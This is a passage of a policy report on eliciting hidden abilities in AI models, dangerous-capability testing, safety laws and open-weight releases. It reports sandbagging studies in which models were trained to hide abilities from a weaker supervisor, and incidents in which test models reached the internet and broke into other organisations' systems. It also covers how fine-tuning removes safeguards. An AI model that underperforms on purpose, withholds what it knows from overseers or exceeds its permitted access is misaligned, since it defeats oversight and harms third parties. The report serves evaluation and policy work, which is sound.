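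The testers then got 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune the models, and classified two out of five correctly. Fine-tuning worked better than this result suggests. Training on a single correct example of a task fully restored the performance of both underperforming models, but the testers ran out of time before trying this on the one task where the second model underperformed. Training on other tasks didn't restore it, and neither did training the models to stop refusing.

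The same fine-tuning also improved some of the honest models, so a higher score afterwards didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This is a serious problem for someone trying to catch a dishonest developer, but much less of one for a regulator who wants to know what a model can do, because the higher score shows that whatever the reason for the lower one. The study had only one team of testers and ten models, including five from a practice round, so it can't show how often such tests would succeed.

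More recent work has made hidden abilities harder to recover. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) trained a model to look for security flaws in code and report only those that a weaker model would also find. The weaker model, which played the human supervisor, found about 8% of the hard flaws, while the stronger one found about 71% before this training. After it, the stronger model kept withholding the hard flaws through ten rounds of questioning, and fine-tuning only partly undid this. Its private reasoning still identified the flaws, so it hadn't lost the ability. The supervisor could train it only on the weaker model's answers, the situation Greenblatt and colleagues had warned about.

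Researchers built all these models to underperform, so the studies don't show that ordinary models do the same. But Taylor and colleagues note that a developer could produce such a model by accident, for instance through shallow unlearning.

### The tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published its hardest hacking test so far on 1 December 2026. The test, called Zero Energy, simulates the network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it and, unlike in earlier networks of this kind, did not plant a weakness for models to find.

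According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both Astra models broke into the network in every completed run without human help. Constantin (2026) gives the times and costs in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
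| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took the five hours reported in the headline. Both Astra models formed and tested hypotheses about the network and built their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

The test conditions favoured the models. OpenAI's safeguards against hacking were off. The network had automatic defences, but no security staff were watching it, so the test couldn't show whether the models would have escaped notice or kept their access once someone responded. A setup error also gave them more initial access to internal systems than the institute intended. They had no passwords, but they were effectively in the position of an attacker who had already got inside. The results are good evidence that the models can take over a well-protected network from within, but weaker evidence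 that they can get in from outside. The institute plans to test these two abilities separately in the next version.

Other conditions are harder to classify. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but also less to search. The models also had no internet access, which a real attacker would have.

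The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the results do not reflect performance in public deployment. The institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, and OpenAI told The Guardian that it had launched the model with tighter safeguards. An ordinary customer who asked for the same attack would probably be refused. OpenAI also offers approved security specialists a monitored version that refuses less. The test is a better guide to what those specialists could do.

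The test measured what the weights can do, while the public product's behaviour also depends on its safeguards. If someone stole the weights or the safeguards failed, the institute's result would be a much better guide than the product's refusals.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Testers can also look for knowledge in the numbers a model computes while it works. In AI safety, eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows when its supervisor can't check the answer. For example, if Finke and colleagues' security scanner reports that a flawed program is safe, a supervisor who can't find the flaw can't tell whether the scanner missed it too.

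The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the activations from one layer and computes a weighted sum:

score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

Here a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations, and researchers choose the weights w and the constant b so that the score is high for one kind of example, such as programs with known flaws, and low for another, such as programs without flaws. If the probe also separates new examples correctly, the activations contain information about flaws. The new examples are essential because a probe with 4,000 weights can almost always fit 200 examples perfectly, even if their labels are random.

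In Taylor and colleagues' contest, probes for deception did better than questioning the models. The probes correctly flagged one of the underperforming models on many tasks, but they also raised false alarms, partly because the other team had trained some models to use many double negatives. The testers didn't trust the probes enough to rely on them, but would have done somewhat better if they had.

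Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe finds. A probe could probably tell from Heron's activations whether a chemistry question uses British or American spelling, but Heron's answer about a boiling point shouldn't depend on the spelling. The spelling is in the input, so traces of it may remain in the activations whether or not later layers need them. Similarly, Gekhman and colleagues' classifier recognised right answers that a model had failed to produce in 1,000 attempts, but this doesn't show that the model uses the information the classifier found.

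Researchers can check whether the model uses the information a probe detects by changing the activations and seeing whether the answer changes. If they erase everything the probe can detect about a flaw and the model still reports the flaw, the model didn't need that information in that form. If the model stops reporting the flaw, that is better evidence that it used the information, though a large change could also have disrupted the model in some other way.

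Probing is also harder when the model knows more than its supervisor, because the supervisor can label only the flaws that people can find. On those examples, a probe that detects "this program has a flaw" gives the same results as one that detects "a person would find a flaw here." The two probes differ only on flaws that are too hard for people to find, which nobody can label and which are the ones the supervisor needs help with.

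Internal evidence is therefore most useful as a reason to test further. If a probe suggests that Heron distinguishes correct hazardous procedures from incorrect ones, a tester should put more effort into elicitation before accepting a low score. Reporting the probe's result as a dangerous ability would be a mistake, since no one has yet got the model to do anything dangerous.

### Why failure proves less than success

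A model that completes a properly designed test has the ability to complete it. A success can be misleading if the answers were in the training data, the prompt supplied them, or fine-tuning taught the model the task. Testers can check for all three, and a genuine success still shows the ability even if the model later fails.

A failed test is much harder to interpret, partly because of chance. If the runs are independent, 12 successes in 12 attempts show with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate under those conditions is at least 78%. Twelve failures would show with the same confidence that a model's rate was below 22%, which isn't very reassuring. A model that succeeded 5% of the time would have a 54% chance of failing all 12 runs (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54), yet someone who could try 50 times would have a 92% chance of at least one success.

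More runs would reduce this uncertainty, but only for the same prompts, tools and budget. The institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. The Decoder, describing the institute's tests of open-weight models, says a failure can't show whether a model lacks hacking skill or just loses track of a long plan. A model that just loses track could become dangerous as soon as someone wrote better agent software for it.

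Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that the model solved 39% of "Hard" challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved an "Elite" challenge. Although the solved challenges establish an ability, the failures on "Elite" challenges show only that Irregular's testers didn't get a solution with the methods they used.

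Taylor and colleagues did not allow the honest models in their contest to score more than five percentage points below the originals, because nobody has a reliable way to verify that a model has really lost an ability. Yew shows that a developer may likewise be unable to prove that a model really is weak.

Testers can still make a failure more informative by giving themselves more than a likely attacker would have. They can use a version without refusals, fine-tune it on good examples, provide suitable tools and keep increasing the budget until scores stop rising. McFadyen and colleagues warn that scores may also level off because of a time or step limit, which testers have to rule out. If the model still fails, a less well-equipped attacker would probably fail too. The finding should state who ran the test, how much they spent and which methods they tried. Two inspectors who tested Heron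 on chemistry could then explain why they disagreed, and a law requiring such tests could specify how much effort is enough. The finding should also be dated, because elicitation methods improve.

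## What safety laws and model cards require developers to test and disclose

None of the main AI safety laws specifies a budget, a set of tools or a number of attempts for testing for dangerous abilities. The EU's code of practice comes closest by committing companies to test their models about as hard as a realistic attacker would. California and New York let developers choose most of their testing methods and require them to publish those methods. The US federal government relies on voluntary arrangements and has kept the details of its testing framework secret.

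### The EU's duties for the largest models

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document it. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", which are the most capable ones, whose misuse or failure could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers estimate this number with a rule of thumb:

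operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. Training a 400-billion-parameter model on the same text takes about 3.6 × 10²⁵, so the presumption applies.

The threshold is based on training computation, so a company can tell whether it will probably have these duties before anyone has tested the model. But it doesn't account for what users do with the model later. Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues reviewed, such as giving a model tools, improved performance as much as multiplying the training computation by five would have. On that estimate, the 70-billion-parameter model could perform like one trained with about 3 × 10²⁵ operations without being presumed to have systemic risk. The European Commission can partly address this by designating a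 model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

CSET notes that Article 55(1) contains four obligations. The first is to evaluate the model to identify and mitigate systemic risks, and the others include reporting serious incidents and protecting the model against theft and attack. These obligations apply to the model itself, regardless of which chatbot uses it.

The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal questions to developers on 24 August. A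 2026 amending law postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, which cover particular uses of AI, to December 2027 and August 2028, but it did not delay the duties for general-purpose models.

### How hard the EU's code requires companies to test

The details of how to evaluate a model are in a voluntary code of practice, not in Article 55 itself. Regulators presume that a company following the code complies with the Act, which CSET calls a strong incentive to sign. According to the European Commission, the code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, but its safety chapter is only for the few whose models have systemic risk.

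The safety chapter has an appendix on elicitation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods that reduce the risk of underestimating the model or being deceived by it. Their effort must match both what potential misusers could do and how the company expects people to use the model. The examples include more computing time, tools, agent software and fine-tuning.

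This is an explicit duty to look for latent knowledge. If the company behind Heron, the imaginary model from earlier sections, lets customers fine-tune it, a chemistry test without fine-tuning would not satisfy the duty. Testers would have a weaker reason to fine-tune a model that people can reach only through Heron Chat, unless they thought someone might steal the weights. The duty therefore already accounts for how hard the knowledge is to extract, since the required effort depends on who the likely attackers are and what resources they have.

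It also leaves room for two companies to disagree honestly about whether their likely attacker is a bored student or a foreign intelligence service, in which case they would run very different tests. The advantage of "state of the art" is that the duty becomes stricter as methods improve, but a company can't know exactly what it will have to do next year.

METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote an example of a company safety framework based partly on the code. The framework schedules lighter and fuller tests at fixed points during development and deployment, and it includes safety margins. Suppose a company plans to strengthen its safeguards if a model scores 60% on a chemistry test, but its testers believe better elicitation could add 15 points. With a margin for that uncertainty, the company would strengthen them at 45%.

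Practice in 2025 was at least moving in this direction. The Future of Life Institute compared the documentation for eight developers' models and noted hacking tests with flexible token limits and results that allowed five attempts per question. Those models are old now, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well companies test today.

The public may not see much of this evidence. Under the code, companies report to the regulator and keep detailed records for at least ten years. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, they publish summaries only when that is needed to reduce risks, and they can be exempt from publishing if a model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

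### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies much more on publication. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's figure, so the 400-billion-parameter model above would exceed the EU's threshold but not California's. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

California requires these large developers to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework." The law firm Latham & Watkins says the framework covers how the company identifies and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights, and governs its internal use of its models.

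A developer must also publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new model or a substantially modified one, as Morrison Foerster (2025) describes. For large developers, the report includes the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and any involvement of outside evaluators. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) points out that a company can meet this duty with a model card, the document in which developers usually publish a model's uses, test results and limits. (The longer ones are called system cards.)

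The assessments concern what a model could help someone do, so SB 53 isn't limited to ordinary outputs. But the company carries them out under its own framework, and the law has no equivalent of the EU code's appendix on elicitation. A company could run a weak test, describe it accurately and report a low score. Publication is presumably meant to let outside experts criticise such a test, but they can do so only if the model card gives enough detail.

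### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments brought it close to California's law, so companies should not have to prepare two sets of paperwork. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the amended act uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and drops an earlier condition that training had to cost more than $100 million. Davis Polk lists the main duties as filing disclosures, publishing risk management documents and reporting safety incidents, and says the heaviest ones apply to large developers.

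The amendments also cut the maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a company up to $1 million (previously $10 million), and each later one up to $3 million (previously $30 million).

Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that New York's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the Act. This difference from California could matter for testing, because the department might use that power to say how thoroughly companies should describe their tests. It is less clear whether it could also prescribe elicitation methods.

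### Federal testing and the White House accord

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, gave federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. The head of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can ask for a decision while a model is under development. They can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.

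The order therefore concerns what a model can do, and it applies before the public has seen any output. But it covers only hacking, so a model with dangerous knowledge of chemistry could fall outside it. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out a licensing requirement, though *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

The quality of these tests is hard to judge. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had finished the voluntary framework in August without publishing it. The administration later declined to give key documents to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether the government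 tests them with their safeguards off.

On 29 September, six companies signed a separate agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (The administration uses "super intelligence" as its name for AI.) The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's company, which appears as xAI in some accounts and SpaceX in others. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

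- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that receives the reports

The accord originally had no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the companies have since agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance by then. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

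The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying the controls should ensure models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This standard mainly covers how models behave. An auditor could find that a company's monitoring works perfectly without investigating what the model could do under someone else's control. The accord also creates no legal duty, though Trump called it morally binding.

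### Separating ability from safeguards

SB 53 requires a large developer to set thresholds for dangerous abilities in its framework and describe the measures it takes when a model reaches them. The developer must also review whether those measures are adequate before it releases the model or uses it extensively itself. Checking whether a model has reached a threshold requires different tests from checking whether the measures are adequate.

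To assess Heron's chemistry capabilities, the company should first test a version without refusals or filters and give its testers good tools. If that version exceeds the threshold, the company then turns the refusals and filters back on and has skilled people try to get the same help from Heron Chat. If they fail, it can reasonably release Heron Chat, but it should still treat the weights as dangerous, guard them against theft, and think very hard before publishing them.

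Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are one model with different safeguards, so a finding about the model's underlying ability applies to both products, while a finding that Fable 5's filters work applies only to Fable 5. The two kinds of finding also go out of date for different reasons. Better elicitation can overturn a conclusion that a model lacks an ability, and a change to a filter can invalidate a safeguard test within hours.

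### What a reader can tell about Astra

The published results for OpenAI's Astra models include both kinds of evidence. The break-ins in the AI Security Institute's tests, which were run with the safeguards off, show what the weights can do. The 91.5% refusal rate that OpenAI reported is evidence about how well the model resists misuse.

Neither result shows how likely a customer is to get serious help with a break-in. The refusal rate means that 8.5% of the requests got through. If every request had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once with a probability of

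1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

If instead a few types of request always work and the rest never do, repeating a failed request is useless, but an attacker who finds one that works can use it every time. The percentage is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show which one applies. It also doesn't show whether the answers that got through would have helped with an attack as long and complicated as the institute's, or whether OpenAI would have noticed and closed the account first.

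A more useful model card would list, next to each result, which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were on, how many attempts they allowed and how much they spent. Without those details, a low score could mean a weak model, a working filter or a test that was too brief.

### Whether these rules overlook latent knowledge

Some of these measures cover only what a model outputs, but others also cover what it could be made to output.

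| Measure | What it mainly covers | When it applies | Who gets the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | AI products and their outputs | When people use the system or see its output | Users and the public |
| AI Act, Article 53 | Documentation of the model | When the model enters the EU market | Regulators and companies building on the model |
| AI Act, Article 55, and the code | Dangerous abilities and safeguards | Throughout the model's life, with some doubt about internal models | Mainly regulators |
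| SB 53 | Catastrophic risks and safeguards | At release, with separate duties for internal use | The public, and the state for internal use |
| RAISE Act | Much the same as SB 53 | From January 2027 | The public and the state |
| June 2026 order | Hacking ability | Before release, if the developer agrees | Federal agencies |
| September 2026 accord | Abilities and alignment | During training and deployment | Auditors and a board committee |

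Article 50, which took effect in August 2026, requires chatbots to identify themselves as AI and companies to label deepfakes. It doesn't cover what the weights contain. The general documentation duties under Article 53 cover how the developer built and trained the model, but a small provider can complete the forms without trying to elicit latent knowledge. The complaint is right about rules like these, though a label on a deepfake is useful regardless of what else is in the model.

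It is much weaker for the frontier safety rules, which exist because of abilities that most users never see. Their main limitation is that they cover only knowledge that could pose a systemic or catastrophic risk, which could include Heron's chemistry but not the song lyrics or Anna Keller's address. A company could test thoroughly for weapons knowledge and never check whether its model recites novels. The copyright chapter of the EU's code does commit signatories to safeguards against infringing outputs, but it does not settle whether the weights contain a copy.

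### Models that a company keeps for itself

A company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. The model may write software, run experiments and handle confidential files, with fewer safeguards than a public product. A law that applies only at release would not cover this internal use.

Several incidents are good evidence that unreleased or test versions of models deserve attention. Mascellino reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and accessed other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta and OpenAI have also disclosed testing incidents. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the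 break-in from a company blog post, according to Yicai, a Chinese financial news outlet.

Under SB 53, a company that never releases a model doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it, but a large developer's framework must still cover internal use. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. An earlier draft would have made these assessments public. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, lawmakers removed them from the public disclosure requirements and made the summaries confidential.

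Companies will probably be franker in confidential summaries than in public ones, and the summaries can help the state understand a risk that is building up. But three months is too long for them to serve as a warning when a risk develops quickly. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over the institute's test network in 15.4 hours.

New York's wording may be broader. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* quotes the Act as applying to models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, which seems to include a model that a company trains there and uses only internally. The duty to publish information about that model may still depend on its release.

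The AI Act is less clear. Its duties generally begin when a company places a model on the EU market. Recital 97, which guides how courts read the Act, would exempt a model that a company uses for purely internal processes if it isn't essential to a service for others and doesn't affect people's rights. It also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to their duties, so a company and the Commission could disagree about whether an internal model above the systemic-risk threshold is exempt. If the company later sells a product based on that model, the exemption stops mattering, but by then the company may have been using the model internally for a year.

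The White House accord covers internal models most simply, since its controls apply during training as well as deployment, but it is also the measure a company can most easily abandon. The June order does less for internal models because it ties the period of government access to the date of a planned release to trusted partners, and a company that plans no release has no such date.

### Dangerous detail

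A thorough report on a model's abilities might help people who want to misuse it. The report could identify the agent software that made the model good at hacking, or show that one model is much better than its rivals at planning an attack. This risk is a serious objection to publishing test questions and transcripts, but not to testing models or giving the results to a regulator who can keep them confidential.

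Existing rules already keep some sensitive test details from the public. Under the EU's code, developers send full reports to the regulator. SB 53 lets companies redact information to protect public safety, and the federal hacking tests are classified. A public model card can omit the prompts and still state that testers fine-tuned the model, made 50 attempts and reached a certain level. Criminals will still be able to learn from the card which model is worth stealing, though they could learn much of that from the company's advertising.

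Keeping the rules secret is harder to defend than keeping the results secret. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wants the federal framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The large companies that have read the framework can prepare for the government's tests, which gives them an advantage over developers who don't know what the tests cover.

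### The burden on smaller developers

Good testing needs specialists, which a start-up may not have. Lawmakers have mostly responded by exempting small companies from the expensive duties. The EU's safety chapter was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, and the heaviest duties in California and New York begin at $500 million in revenue.

Testing is a modest cost for a company that trains a model this large. The WMDP questions on hazardous knowledge cost over $200,000 to develop, about 0.2% of the $100 million training-cost threshold in New York's original bill. Anyone can now use those questions for free. Building something like the institute's simulated network takes months, but several companies or a government could share it.

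The exemptions leave a gap because revenue indicates how much regulation a company can afford, not what its model can do. A well-funded laboratory with no customers could train a model as capable as OpenAI's and still avoid the duties for large developers. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need another law. Instead of extending every duty, lawmakers could more cheaply require anyone who trains a model above the computing threshold to run a short test for a few dangerous abilities, and require a full assessment only if the model scores highly.

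## Releasing model weights to the public

If the company behind Heron publishes the model's weights, Heron Chat's filters no longer apply to the copies that people run themselves, and anyone can fine-tune away the refusal training. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) mentions thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

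The company can't recall the copies either. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then restored the old version after outside testers found the new one excessively flattering and too willing to encourage self-harm. OpenAI couldn't do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. If Anna Keller asks the company to erase her address after it releases Heron, it can change its own copy, but everyone who has already downloaded the model will still have the address.

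People can also apply better elicitation methods to the same weights years later. If only Heron Chat were available, the company could respond to a new technique by tightening a filter, but it can do almost nothing now that the weights are public. A rule based on the outputs of the version the developer uploaded would cover only one of the many versions people use, so latent knowledge matters more for open-weight models than anywhere else.

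### OpenAI's worst-case test of its own model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous other people could make it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) notes that developers had usually reported how often an open-weight model refused unsafe requests, which measures only the released version's behavior. OpenAI's researchers instead fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, then compared it with existing models.

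The researchers assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and general ability hardly changed. For biology, they also trained it on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on 264 exercises from security contests.

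One of the biology tests required long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version scored higher than the human expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned version was still much worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

Wallace and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help with creating known threats. The fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, with web browsing.

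The hacking training achieved little. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3, and no model got through any of the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. That many attempts would probably deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI concluded that the release might add slightly to the biological risk from open models, and published the weights. The researchers didn't fine-tune the rival open models, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with those and made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison than it was. But they also used small training sets and simple agent software, and they didn't try adding back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A patient attacker might get more out of the model than they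 did. OpenAI also chose the thresholds and had an interest in the result. Even so, OpenAI's test is a much better one for an open release than counting refusals.

Few other developers seem to have copied it. Casper and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such fine-tuning tests before release. Their examples are mostly from 2025, so this is weaker evidence about the newest models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports a more recent test by SaferAI, another non-profit. GLM-5.2, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks, so an attacker would have had no refusals to remove for those tasks.

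### Safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning

Researchers have tried to build safeguards into a model's weights that fine-tuning can't easily remove. According to Casper and colleagues, a few dozen training steps can consistently undo the best ordinary safety training and unlearning. Papers that introduce stronger defences often report that these defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of training examples. The best have lasted only several hundred steps when attacked by other researchers, which suggests that developers test their own methods too gently. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's knowledge and fluency, as tamper attack resistance did in the unlearning tests.

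An attack's cost in dollars is a more useful measure than its number of steps. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may cost an attacker only tens of dollars. A defence that makes an attack 100 times more expensive might only raise the price from 50 cents to $50.

Filtering the training data had looked like the most durable safeguard because O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) disputes the usual explanation that these models resist tampering because they lack the information. It argues that resistance also depends on how the model represents its weights, which can vary without changing what the model knows.

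A simple case shows how this is possible. Suppose one part of a model multiplies its input by a weight w. A developer can store a different number, v, and define w = k × v, with k fixed at 0.1. The outputs are exactly the same as before. But fine-tuning now adjusts v, and with the same settings each step has a smaller effect on w:

new change in w = k² × old change in w

With k = 0.1, the model takes about 100 times as many steps to retrain, although it contains the same information. An attacker who noticed this could convert the model back to the ordinary form or take larger steps.

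The paper reports that it took little effort to reproduce the filtered models' apparent resistance by changing the parameterization of an unfiltered model. It concludes that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own. The filtered models did lack the hazardous knowledge when training ended, but a regulator shouldn't accept "survives 10,000 steps" as proof that the knowledge will be hard to restore.

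These claims are hard to compare because testing is inconsistent. *TamperBench* addresses this by testing 21 open-weight models against the same nine attacks. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which argues for a middle path on open weights, calls built-in safeguards promising but at an early stage. For now, developers should assume that a determined person can remove any built-in safeguard.

A staged release is more dependable. The developer first offers the model as a service, watches how people use it, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming happens. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) describes one example. The Chinese company Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November. Twelve days is a short time to discover what a model can do. Waiting a few months before releasing the weights, and letting outside testers fine-tune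 the model on the company's servers, would give the developer a real chance to decide against publishing them.

### The benefits of open weights

The case for publishing weights is strong for most models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several practical benefits. People can run an open model on their own computers without sending data to its developer, adapt it to a particular job, and rely on it without anyone changing or withdrawing it. A hospital could use such a model on patient records that it would never send to a chatbot company.

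Competition from open models can also make AI much cheaper, which helps attackers as well as legitimate users. In AISI's tests, one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far through the network, so these aren't prices for the same result.

Outside researchers depend heavily on open weights for work such as measuring how much text from books a model has memorized or running relearning tests. As a result, the public knows most about latent knowledge in the models whose safeguards are easiest to remove. If every developer kept its weights secret, the public would have to rely much more on companies' own accounts of what their models contain.

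### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made it the centre of the debate in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They argue that a critic who shows that someone could misuse an open model should also say what people can already do with closed models, search engines and other tools, how well existing defences work, and how hard it would be to defend against whatever the open model adds. For example, a model that writes convincing phishing emails adds less risk if email filters still catch the messages. They found that most of the earlier misuse studies they examined had not established how much risk open models added.

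In its July 2024 report on open weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found too little evidence either to justify restrictions at the time or to rule them out for the future. It recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and prepare to act if the risks grew.

The main objection to judging a release by its marginal risk is that small increments add up. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it scores 60 on a chemistry test, the best open model scores 40, and each new release beats the last by three points. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little, yet the seventh release scores 61. Two developers who plan to publish equally capable models in the same week could each cite the other's plans to argue that their own release adds little. Wallace and colleagues relied partly on marginal risk to justify releasing gpt-oss,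 but they warned about this problem and recommended that developers also consider absolute risk.

Both sides are right, one about a developer's decision and the other about a government's. A developer that withholds a model no better than those already available gives up the benefits of openness and protects almost nobody. But a government has to consider the whole series of releases, so it should compare each one with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any of these models existed. It also needs a limit on absolute ability, above which the fact that someone else has already published something similar is no longer enough to justify a release.

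### American export controls

The US briefly had an export rule for model weights that reflected marginal risk. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with exceptions for allied countries. It did not restrict weights that a developer had published. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open ones, presumably because controlling them would achieve little.

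On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The administration objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to diplomatic relations. The rule would not have prevented a company from publishing its weights, so it mainly protected closed models against transfer abroad. Its exemption would also be much more generous now, because the best open models are so close to the best closed ones that many closed models would qualify within months.

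### The AI Act's open-source exemption

The EU's AI Act places fewer duties on developers of open models. Under Article 53, a developer that publishes a model's weights, architecture and usage information under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to prepare the usual technical documentation or write guidance for companies that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

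This exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Their developers have to evaluate them and reduce the risks whether or not the weights are public. That is sensible, because a developer has less control over a model after publishing its weights, and the most capable models can do the most harm.

The computing threshold makes it less certain which models this limit covers. Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters but uses only 55 billion of them for each token, a common design that saves computation. Engineers count only the parameters in use when they estimate training operations, so Ergo would reach the threshold of 10²⁵ at about 30 trillion training tokens:

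6 × 55 billion × 30 trillion ≈ 10²⁵

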